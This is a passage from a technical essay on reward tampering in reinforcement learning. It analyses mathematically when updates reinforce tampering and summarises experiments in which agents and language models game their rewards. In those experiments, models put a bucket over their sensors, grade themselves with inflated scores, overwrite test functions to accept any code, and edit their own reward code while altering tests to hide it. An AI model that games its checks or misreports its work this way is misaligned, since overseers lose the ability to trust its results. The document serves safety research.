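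The same comparison works over several steps if the inflation is discounted. In the button example, the altered function adds 9 to the reward at steps two and three, which is worth 8.1 + 7.29 = 15.39 from step one. Subtracting the reward of 1 lost by not working at step one gives the earlier figure of 14.39. If the button worked only some of the time, pressing it would still have the higher expected return as long as it worked in more than about 6.5% of attempts (1/15.39), so an agent can learn to press a button that fails nine times out of ten.

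A designer might hope that small errors in the reward do only limited damage, and they do. Suppose the observed reward never differs from the intended one by more than $\varepsilon$, and compare two Q-learners, one trained on each. If their estimates for the next state differ by at most $d$, their update targets differ by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma d$, since taking a maximum can't widen the gap. Repeated updates shrink any larger gap until it satisfies $d = \varepsilon + \gamma d$, so in the end

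$$|Q_{\text{observed}} - Q_{\text{intended}}| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If sensor error changes the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, it can shift a Q-value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the largest possible shift is 1. The values of two actions can shift in opposite directions, so their ranking can flip only if their intended values are within $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of each other. This is also the most intended return the agent can lose by optimizing the observed reward.

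For tampering, the bound is correct but nearly useless. The altered reward function in the button example is off by 9 per step, which gives a bound of 90 at $\gamma = 0.9$, in a task where working without tampering earns 2.71. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues considered assuming that this kind of error is small, but rejected the assumption because all their examples of corrupted reward violate it. In one example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and receives the maximum reward for doing nothing useful.

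### When the state hides the tampering

The trace above relied on the learner being able to tell an episode with an altered reward function from an ordinary one. Suppose it can't, so that steps two and three look the same whether or not the agent pressed. Both first actions then lead to the same observed state, and one-step Q-learning uses the same estimate for what follows:

$$Q(\text{press}) = 0 + 0.9\,Q(S_2) \qquad\qquad Q(\text{work}) = 1 + 0.9\,Q(S_2)$$

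The value of pressing ends up exactly 1 below that of working, whatever $Q(S_2)$ is. The inflated rewards raise $Q(S_2)$, but this raises the values of both first actions equally. If the agent presses in half of all episodes, the average reward at each later step is 5.5, and the values settle at 9.4 for pressing and 10.4 for working. The agent still presses sometimes when it explores, but it prefers to work. These long-run values assume a small step size. With a large step size, each action's value depends on the value of $Q(S_2)$ when the agent last took that action, so pressing can temporarily rank above working.

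Methods that use the full return reach the opposite ranking on the same data. The returns after a press still average 17.1 and those after working 2.71, so REINFORCE credits pressing as before, and so does a value learner that waits for the end of the episode. In fact, a single additional observed reward is enough. With two-step returns, pressing gets 0 + 9 and working gets 1 + 0.9 before both add the same estimate for step three, which puts pressing ahead by 7.1. For a learner with eligibility traces, the long-run difference between pressing and working is

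$$-1 + 8.1\lambda + 7.29\lambda^2$$

This turns positive once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11. PPO commonly estimates advantages in a similar way with $\lambda = 0.95$, so it would credit the press. A policy-gradient method that computed advantages from one reward and a learned value for the next state would not credit the press.

The later rewards therefore reinforce pressing only if the update links them to the press, either through a long enough return or through a state that records the press. Memory can provide that record. If the learner's input at each step includes the previous step, as it did for Leike and colleagues' Rainbow agent, the learner can tell at step two that it has just pressed. Even if it has forgotten this by step three, the value of pressing is again 7.1 higher than that of the alternative. Hiding the altered function from the agent is therefore weak protection, and it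 fails completely against tampering that inflates the reward in the same step.

Another of their environments produced a similar split. The agent had to pass a tile that, half the time, froze it in place until the end of the episode, losing it 1 point per step. A button, reached by a detour, disabled this interruption. A2C, a policy-gradient method using five-step returns, learned to press the button, while one-step Rainbow ignored it. Rainbow's result depended on which move it updated. When an interruption replaced the agent's move with a different one, Rainbow updated the value of the move that the environment executed, so the value of heading for the goal never reflected the interruptions. This result parallels the hidden-state case but doesn't test it, because the button disabled an off-switch without changing the reward function, and the difference in return was only 4 points.

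The theory in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* assumes that the agent always receives an accurate signal of its state. The paper's open questions include what happens when the state is hidden or when that signal is also corrupt.

### Inflated rewards and inflated prediction errors

After the third press in the trace, the prediction errors are zero because the learner expects 17.1 from pressing and gets it. The estimates now include the inflation, so a fourth press would not change them. The agent still prefers pressing, but it would switch to an honest option with an observed return of 18. A learned baseline comes to include inflation in the same way.

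Interference with the prediction error itself would behave differently. In 2004, the neuroscientist A. David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, used this difference to model drug addiction. Brief bursts of dopamine in the brain resemble prediction errors. They follow unexpected rewards, and they fade once an animal has learned to expect the reward. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the animal expected the dose. Redish represented this by adding a drug term $D$ to the prediction error on moving from state $S$ to the drug state $S'$. For a delay of one step, the rule is

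$$\delta = \max\Big(\gamma\big[R(S') + V(S')\big] - V(S) + D,\;\; D\Big)$$

where $V$ is the learned value of a state. Adding $D$ would not have been enough on its own. Without the maximum, $V(S)$ would rise by $D$ and the error would return to zero, exactly as if the drug were a somewhat larger reward. The maximum keeps the error from ever falling below $D$, so each dose raises the value of the state before it by at least the learning rate times $D$, without limit.

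In the simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a $D$ of only 0.025. At a learning rate of 0.1, $D$ adds at least 0.0025 to the learned value with each dose. After 1,000 doses it has added at least 2.5, which is more than the ordinary reward. The simulated agents chose the drug less often when the alternative reward was larger, but as they gained experience of the drug, it took a larger alternative to turn them away from it. Redish doubted that values in a real brain grow without bound, and showed that the model behaves similarly if dopamine loses 1% of its effect with each dose. This change keeps all values finite.

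Researchers can test the model's prediction with a standard procedure called blocking. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and then gets a light and the tone together before the same food, it learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to drive learning. If cocaine always produces a positive error, an animal given cocaine instead of food should learn about the light anyway.

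The animal evidence for cocaine went against this prediction. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested whether cocaine perpetually signals a larger-than-expected reward and found that blocking occurred. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) then revised Redish's model so that long-term drug use raises the threshold a reward has to exceed, and the revised model predicts blocking with cocaine. The evidence for nicotine is less clear. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders* tested 134 rats with either food or nicotine as the reward and reported that blocking failed in one group.

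An artificially produced prediction error can drive learning. Keiflin and Janak describe a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, who trained rats to expect sugar after a sound and then added a light. The rats learned about the light when the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons as the expected sugar arrived, but not when the stimulation came at other times. This supports the idea that dopamine acts as a teaching signal, but it does not specifically support the part of Redish's rule that prevents the error from returning to zero. An unexpectedly large helping of sugar would also produce a positive error for a while, so only long training would show whether the effect of the stimulation wears off.

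For an artificial learner, the equivalent of Redish's drug would be an action that changes how the training code calculates the prediction error. Reward tampering corrupts only the reward used in that calculation, so the learned value of tampering stops rising when it reaches the inflated return.

### Early experiments

Two sets of experiments from 2017 tested value-based learners on corrupted rewards. They used small grids and, by current standards, very small networks or none, so they are easy to check against the update rule.

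The 2017 experiments by Everitt and colleagues placed an agent on a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with an intended and observed reward of 0.9 per step. One corrupted tile had an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. Empty tiles paid 0.1 and bumping into a wall paid 0. The agent could move or stay put, saw its own coordinates, and discounted with $\gamma = 0.9$. The experimenters ran each learner 100 times for a million steps. One Q-learner took random actions 10% of the time, and another, the softmax version, chose among all actions at random with a preference for higher Q-values. For comparison, a "quantilizing" agent explored the whole grid, picked at random one of the tiles whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. The averages per step, with that threshold at 0.5, were:

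| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, intended | Softmax, observed | Softmax, intended | Quantilizing, observed | Quantilizing, intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.943 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.671 | 0.074 | 0.931 | 0.621 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.657 | 0.111 | 0.926 | 0.666 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupted tile. By the threshold rule, the inflation of 1 outweighed the loss of 0.9 in intended reward, so the observed reward there was higher, though by only 0.1 per step. Adding uncorrupted goal tiles didn't help, because the corrupted tile still had the highest value. It did help the quantilizing agent by making it less likely to draw the corrupted tile, although that agent's results varied widely from run to run.

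The corruption in this grid was a fixed property of one tile, so the agent encountered it rather than caused it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues left for future work the case where the agent's own actions can change the corruption. Q-learning works the same way in both cases as long as the state identifies where the inflated reward occurs, as the coordinates did in this grid.

A more sophisticated learner could not have solved the problem in general from the same data. To prove this, the paper takes any intended reward function with values between 0 and 1 and replaces each reward $r$ with $1 - r$. Some pattern of corruption makes the two versions produce identical observations, so an agent behaves identically in both. If it earns an intended total of $g$ over $t$ steps in one version, it earns $t - g$ in the other. Without some assumption about the corruption, every agent's worst-case loss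 is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. An ordinary learner has particular difficulty detecting the corruption because it learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no second reading to compare.

In the tomato-watering task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent caused the corruption itself. It watered tomatoes by walking over them, each tomato had a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward was the number of tomatoes that looked watered. When the agent stepped into a cell with a bucket, the bucket covered its head and every tomato looked watered. A separate score, which the agent never received, counted the tomatoes that were actually watered. The agent tampered with the inputs to the reward function and left the function itself intact. Because the bucket inflated the reward in the same step, the agent needed bootstrapping only to learn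 the walk to it.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, in episodes of at most 100 steps. Rainbow's share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 steps, which gave it many opportunities to find the bucket by chance. Both agents learned to use the bucket, and they achieved high observed reward but scored poorly on the hidden count. The paper shows these results in plots and doesn't list the numbers.

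The experimenters also discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise from unstable training. If "worst" meant the lowest observed reward, this would have favored runs that found the bucket, so the results are better evidence of what these learners do when training succeeds than of how often training leads to tampering. Both algorithms needed a good deal of tuning to maximize even the visible reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since reused the tomato task and several others from the suite to test agents built on language models.

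## When inflated reward does not strengthen tampering

In the tomato task, Rainbow's early random moves gave it many chances to find the bucket. An agent that never finds the bucket never receives the inflated reward, so its updates can't strengthen tampering. The return after tampering must also differ from the return after other behavior, and the inflated reward must enter the update that covers the tampering action. If any of these conditions fails in the button example, the updates no longer push the agent systematically toward pressing.

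### Trying the action

How long a policy-gradient learner takes to adopt the button depends heavily on how often it presses at the start. To calculate this, suppose that the learner follows the exact gradient of the expected return instead of estimating it from sampled episodes. The log-odds of pressing, $\theta$, then grow at a rate of $14.39\,p(1-p)$ per unit of training time, where training time is the step size multiplied by the number of updates. Since $1/(p(1-p)) = e^{-\theta} + 2 + e^{\theta}$, the time from the starting log-odds $\theta_0$ to a 50% pressing rate, where $\theta = 0$, is

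$$T = \frac{1}{14.39}\int_{\theta_0}^{0}\big(e^{-\theta} + 2 + e^{\theta}\big)\,d\theta = \frac{e^{-\theta_0} - e^{\theta_0} - 2\theta_0}{14.39}$$

If the initial probability of pressing is 1%, this time is (99 − 0.01 + 9.19)/14.39, or about 7.5 units, which is 75 updates with a step size of 0.1. If the initial probability is 0.01%, it is (9,999 + 18.4)/14.39, or about 696 units, which is 6,960 updates. The largest term, $e^{-\theta_0}$, is the initial odds against pressing, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to the initial probability. About 99% of the 696 units pass before the pressing rate reaches 1%.

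These figures are for a policy with a single log-odds parameter. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give each action its own preference, which changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. Using separate preferences would halve both times.

The exact gradient includes the return for pressing the button even if the agent has never pressed it, but an agent that learns from samples has to press it before that return can affect learning. If the agent presses in 0.01% of episodes, it has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a press, and its data then look the same as if the button did nothing. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) finds that learning from samples has the same sensitivity to the starting policy and the same long plateaus as the exact method.

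Competition from a third action can further delay the learning of tampering. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent initially takes the best action 1% of the time, the second-best 5% and the worst 94%. Both of the better actions beat the average reward of about 0.15, but the preference for the second-best grows more than four times as fast because the agent takes it more often. The policy first moves toward the second-best action and needs over 7,000 updates to move away from it. If tampering had the highest reward and honest work the second-highest, early success at the work could postpone tampering for a long time. Mei and Osband's modified update gives more weight to rare actions that beat expectations, so the policy leaves the second-best action much sooner. It would presumably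 speed up the learning of rare tampering as well.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports nearly the same dependence on the starting probability in language models. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems while other language models judged its answers. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of answers with that pattern they expected the judge to accept per training step. In all 12 main runs in which the model came to exploit the judge, it first adopted the pattern with the highest exposure, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. The model rarely produced these patterns on its own, so the researchers planted them in its earlier fine-tuning data. In three control runs without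 planted patterns, the model didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. The model gamed the judges rather than overwriting them, but the update credits both behaviours in the same way.

Engineers often raise the starting probability of tampering without meaning to. If an agent that would press 0.01% of the time also chooses at random between its two actions in 2% of episodes, it presses in about 1% of them. Random actions are much less likely to produce tampering that takes several steps. With four possible moves per step, a particular sequence of five moves comes up by chance once in 1,024 attempts, and a sequence of ten about once in a million. An exploration bonus, extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, can lead an agent along such a sequence before it receives any inflated reward. Many policy-gradient methods also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random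 and keeps the probabilities of rare actions from shrinking to zero. Mei and colleagues proved that this bonus makes exact gradient ascent converge much faster, though to a policy that is still somewhat random.

A pretrained language model may begin reinforcement learning already knowing what a test file is and how to edit one. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit the file that checked their answers. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, cheating peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero in Llama3.1-8B. In a further test with 2,000 fine-tuning examples per condition, three smaller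 models began cheating sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples contained cheating than when 5% did.

How often a policy cheats at the start of training does not alone determine how soon cheating becomes common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, analyzed 325 training runs on coding problems, most of them in a setup where the model could write the function that tested its own code. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where they cheated in half of all attempts. Policies reached that point sooner when they made more attempts per problem. This fits the fact that a larger group of attempts is more likely to include a rare behavior. A behavior with a 1% probability per attempt appears at least once in 15% of groups of 16 attempts and in 47% of groups of 64.

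### Differences between attempts

Even frequent tampering isn't reinforced if nothing else does worse. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes what happens in GRPO when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. Each reward equals the group mean, so all advantages are zero and the group contributes no gradient. Suppose that attempts are independent, tamper with probability $p$, and differ in reward only through tampering. By the formula in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a group of $g$ attempts then carries no signal with probability

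$$p^g + (1-p)^g$$

In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all of them tamper or none do is 92% when the agent tampers 1% of the time, and also 92% when it tampers 99% of the time. If all eight then receive the same reward, the group provides no learning signal, so learning slows both when tampering is rare and when it is nearly constant. Groups with equal rewards are also common in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports them in 59% of the steps of a standard run on mathematics problems, rising from 54% early in training to 62% late.

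*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all attempts in a group receive the same reward, only the KL penalty, if the designer uses one, still changes the policy. This penalty discourages the policy from drifting from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. If the reference model rarely tampers, the penalty can bring honest attempts back into the groups. Tampering then has a positive advantage again, so the penalty only slows the return to tampering unless it is strong enough to outweigh the reward.

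Each accepted answer is also reinforced less when many other answers are accepted. Lyu and colleagues found that, early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted worthless answer therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The model exploited the judge only on the hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and only on the easy problems in none. The two sets of problems also differed in source, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Deng and colleagues found that teaching easy problems first makes cheating start earlier. They suggest a related explanation, that the hard problems then come late, when correct answers are scarce and offer little competition to cheating.

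Permanent tampering can eliminate the difference in return between pressing the button and not pressing it. Suppose the designer never restores the reward function that the button altered, and the altered function gives a reward of 10 for any action, including another press. Every later episode then returns 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, whatever the agent does. Once the baseline reaches 27.1, all advantages are zero, so the agent stops learning both to press the button and to do its task.

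If the altered function still rewards only work, the updates weaken pressing instead of strengthening it. A single press has already inflated every later reward for work, so pressing again would return 17.1, while working would return 27.1.

While a learned baseline catches up to 27.1, the learner strengthens whatever the agent does. If the baseline closes 10% of the gap per update, it is only 4.15 after the first press, so the next episode has an advantage of 22.95. If the agent also makes an irrelevant left or right turn in each episode, this update raises the probability of the turn it took from 50% to 76% at a step size of 0.1. Each agent goes through this catch-up period only once, so later episodes don't average the effect out. If an agent has mostly worked until then, the effect will usually strengthen working.

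*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) calls this effect of a low baseline "committal" behavior. In one experiment, two actions gave rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline stayed at −1, so both actions looked better than expected. Between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the action with zero reward, depending on the step size. These runs used natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes to the preferences for rare actions. Ordinary policy gradient is less prone to the problem. Chung and colleagues also proved that learning converges to the action with the highest reward if the learner samples every action with high enough probability at each step. When the designer restores the button's reward function between episodes, pressing the button is the action with the highest reward.

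### Getting the inflation into the update

An agent may press the button often and receive large rewards afterward without learning to press it, if the update for the press excludes those rewards. The table shows how changes to the button example affect the return that the update uses. The function is restored between episodes in every row.

| Change to the example | Return for pressing | Return for working |
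|---|---|---|
| Update counts only the current reward | 0 | 1 |
| Update counts two rewards | 0 + 9 = 9 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| $\gamma$ = 0.05 instead of 0.9 | 0 + 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525 | 1 + 0.05 + 0.0025 = 1.0525 |
| Agent presses at step 3 instead of step 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewards clipped to at most 1 | 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 2.71 |
| Rewards clipped to at most 1, honest work pays 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.5 × 2.71 = 1.355 |

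A learner that optimizes only the current reward has a one-step horizon ($\gamma = 0$). It learns to work rather than press because pressing gives no immediate reward. Extending the horizon by one step is enough to give pressing the higher return.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, varied the agent's horizon in a grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent can put two blocks into the hole if it first pushes one in front of the camera. Each block in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so a second block increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent with a one-step horizon didn't obstruct the camera, and obstruction became more likely as the horizon grew. The one-step agent also received a score for how useful each action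 would be later, since otherwise nothing would have rewarded it for approaching the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published results for agents trained with PPO. Agents given ordinary training ended with a tampering rate of 91.5%, while those trained with the one-step method didn't tamper and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a one-step horizon doesn't protect against tampering that is rewarded immediately. In the tomato task, an agent standing next to the bucket would still learn to step into it, although it wouldn't learn to cross the garden to get there. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that shortening the horizon removes some incentives for a system to change the people who rate it, but can create others. In one example,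 showing a user conspiracy theories loses the system 100 points at first, but the user then comes to like them and gives 100 points each time. Over two steps the gain only cancels the loss, but over three the system comes out 100 points ahead.

Discounting limits the horizon gradually, by giving later rewards less weight. In the button example, pressing gives the higher return whenever $9\gamma + 9\gamma^2 > 1$, which is true for any $\gamma$ above about 0.10. Designers rarely choose values that low, because the agent would then also ignore the later consequences of its work. At a more typical $\gamma = 0.99$, a single reward inflated by 9 points makes up for one lost step of work if it arrives within 218 steps of the press. If the inflation continues indefinitely once it starts, it can start as late as 676 steps after the press and still make up for the lost step.

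An episode's return includes only the rewards from that episode. An agent that presses at step three gives up a reward of 1 and gets nothing back before the episode ends, so the update weakens the tendency to press, even if the designer never restores the function and the next episode has a return of 27.1. However, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that adding an outer training process can expose an incentive that a short-sighted learner misses. Population-based training, for example, runs many learners side by side and copies the most successful ones. A learner that pressed once at the end of an episode would get a return of 27.1 in each later episode while the others got 2.71, so the outer process would copy it.

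Engineers sometimes clip rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. This differs from PPO's clipping, which limits changes in probability. A cap of 1 reduces the button's inflated rewards from 10 to the ordinary 1, so pressing it yields less total reward than honest work. This works only because honest work already receives the maximum reward. If honest work received 0.5, the altered function could still double that without exceeding the cap, and pressing the button would yield more. The learner must also apply the cap after the point where the agent can interfere.

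The same updates weaken tampering that lowers the observed reward. Suppose a different button breaks the reward process, so that the reward for the whole episode is 0. With a baseline of 2.71, pressing it has an advantage of −2.71, and one update with a step size of 0.1 lowers its probability from 1% to about 0.77%. The agent learns to leave its reward process alone, but it can also learn to avoid corrections by the designer, since these can lower the observed reward too. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that already received reward for rocks would learn to avoid any correction that took this reward away.

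### Avoiding the first press

Because updates use only rewards that the agent has actually received, a capable agent might learn to avoid tampering before it has ever tried it. Suppose an agent has earned all its reward by working, so training has strengthened only work and whatever helps to get work done. Later, the agent becomes able to predict that pressing the button would bring inflated rewards, which would strengthen pressing and leave less work done in future. If its training has left it inclined to get work done, it then has a reason not to press. It becomes even less likely to press, so no inflated reward arrives and no update corrects the avoidance. Similarly, people can avoid an addictive drug they have never tried because they foresee its effects. A designer who accepts this argument would keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it does.

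The argument assumes that the agent's own policy controls exploration. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning doesn't refute it, because the guarantee assumes that the agent keeps trying every action. For example, an agent that chooses once per episode between working and pressing a button, and chooses at random 1% of the time, presses the button in at least 0.5% of episodes, however strongly its learned values favor working.

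Avoidance is also harder to maintain over long training. If the agent has a 0.01% chance of pressing in each episode, the chance that it presses at least once is 63% over 10,000 episodes and 99.995% over 100,000. To keep that chance below 1% over a million episodes, the agent would have to press less than once per 100 million episodes.

Foresight may also favor tampering. An agent that can predict how pressing the button would change its training can probably predict the reward too. Designers' rewards are rarely perfect, so the reward will often differ slightly from the intended task in ordinary training. Whenever it does, a policy that chooses actions for their expected reward earns more than one that simply does the task. The updates may therefore favor the reward-seeking policy before the agent encounters the button. This reply assumes that these differences occur often enough to shape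 the policy, and that what the agent learns from them carries over to the button. The avoidance argument instead assumes that training strengthens the agent's pursuit of the task itself, which depends on what the agent comes to value.

Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that one success may not be enough to start exploitation. In a run without planted patterns, the model produced five worthless answers of the known kinds in 76,800 attempts, and no exploitation followed. In their main runs, the model collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before exploitation took hold. Their updates were small, whereas a single press in the button example can raise the pressing rate from 1% to 5.2%. The reply that appeals to long training therefore works only if updates are large or successes are repeated. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning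 alone also never took up cheating, but a low starting probability would explain this without assuming the models had any foresight.

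## Language models that influence their own grading

A language model can reason in words about how it will be graded, so it may predict the reward for tampering, but the updates that train it are still model-free. The state is the text so far, each action is the next token, and the policy is the network's probabilities for possible next tokens. When an answer is complete, a grader returns a reward. The grader may be a network trained on people's preferences. In mathematics and programming, it is often a program that checks the outcome, an approach that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO then adjusts the probabilities of the answer's tokens according to the answer's advantage.

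The network may encode a lot of information about graders, but the update doesn't use it to predict an action's effects. The update also assigns credit to any reasoning the model writes before acting, because that reasoning consists of tokens too. If the model then alters the grader, GRPO gives the same credit to a sentence about pleasing the grader as to one that mistakenly describes the alteration as a legitimate repair.

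### Models that grade themselves

A model has the most direct influence on its reward when it supplies the grade itself. David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first prove a lemma about when tampering is the best policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. They assume that a tampering action $a_w$ is available in every state and always has an expected observed reward of 1, while every action that works on the task has an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. An agent that always tampers then gets a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. An agent that starts with a task action $a$ gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for that step and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterward. The difference is

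$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

where $Q^*$ is the expected return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.2$, tampering returns 10 and starting with work returns at most 9.2. The discount factor cancels out, so tampering wins even over a one-step horizon. The button example doesn't meet the assumptions, because pressing gives no reward at first.

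The lemma identifies the best policy for observed reward but doesn't show that a learner will find it. Self-grading makes that policy much easier to find, because the model writes a grade every time and can easily write a high one. Each action consists of a response and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the observed reward. A nonsense response graded 1 therefore earns more observed reward than a response honestly graded lower.

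Africa and Ting tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. Accuracy on the summaries meant their overlap with a reference summary. The researchers trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples, under three conditions:

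| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summarization, the reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus average accuracy, was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. These two conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade determined the reward, so the additional 0.37 is attributable to that link. The other 0.55 is overconfidence that appeared even though high grades were not rewarded.

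The low accuracy also follows from the update. A better summary received a higher reward only if it led the model to give itself a higher grade. Once nearly every grade was close to 1, the rewards barely differed, so the advantages were close to zero and the model had little left to learn from.

The comparison between tasks is harder to interpret because inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, so a model that does a task well has little room to inflate its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make tampering more attractive, but this limit could also explain why inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, which the researchers read as a sign that capable models may treat task work and tampering as additive sources of reward. But correct answers added nothing directly to the reward in this condition,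 so Mistral may have kept a skill that the updates didn't disturb.

### Rewriting the tests during training

A coding model is usually graded by an external set of tests, so it has to interfere with them to tamper with its reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but were never prompted to. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. Each of the 200 training steps used 256 attempts.

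Both models tampered, stopped, and then started again, and this pattern held across five random seeds. During roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts replaced the tests with new ones that the model's own solution failed. For about the next 15 steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After that, they began replacing the tests with code that accepted any solution, and this soon became their dominant strategy.

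The update rule can explain both changes. The early tampering earned little, so the updates did not favor it. The later version earned full reward on problems where most honest attempts failed, which gave it a large advantage. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing output looks like from the honest attempts in between. That may have helped, but a few chance attempts with tests that accepted anything would also have been enough to start the second rise.

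To test whether the models returned to tampering because they earned too little reward from honest solutions, the researchers switched to easier problems. Phi-4-mini then kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still returned to tampering. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. As they lowered this limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to tampering sooner. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the limit reduced the credit for honest solutions without making tampering easier.

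After training, Wu and Tang gave every model the chance to tamper, including models that had trained without write access to the tests. They measured problem-solving separately, with the tests protected:

| Model | Could tampering earn reward in training? | Tampered when given the chance | Solved problems with protected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
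| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

All four models could tamper in this final test, but only the two that had earned reward by tampering did so routinely. Those two also became worse at solving the problems, much as summarization got worse under self-grading.

Models can also learn different routes to the same reward. In the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model whose fine-tuning data included some cheating ended up cheating in 96.3% of attempts, always by altering the file that checked its answer. A 3-billion-parameter model without this fine-tuning cheated in 60.7% of attempts, always by changing the target number to one it could reach. Both routes earned the same reward, so each model probably learned the one it was already more likely to try.

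Updates can discourage tampering even when it earns more than failure. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for detected cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, while a failed attempt still earned 0. All three penalties brought cheating below 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, and its honest performance recovered. A cheating attempt that earns 0.75 can fall below its group's average once some attempts in the group are correct.

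Some models are slow to learn tampering even when it would increase their reward. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to exploit the graders very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. This fits the idea that learning to tamper depends on a first successful exploit, which such a prompt makes more likely.

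### Tampering that training never rewarded

Credit assignment explains why tampering that earns reward becomes more common, but it doesn't by itself predict how a model will behave in tasks where tampering has never earned reward. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by training an Anthropic language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Gaming became more frequent during training, and some of it carried over to later tasks that the model hadn't yet trained on.

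In a final task, the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, and in a few of those it also altered tests that could have exposed the change. A model without the earlier training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made reward tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

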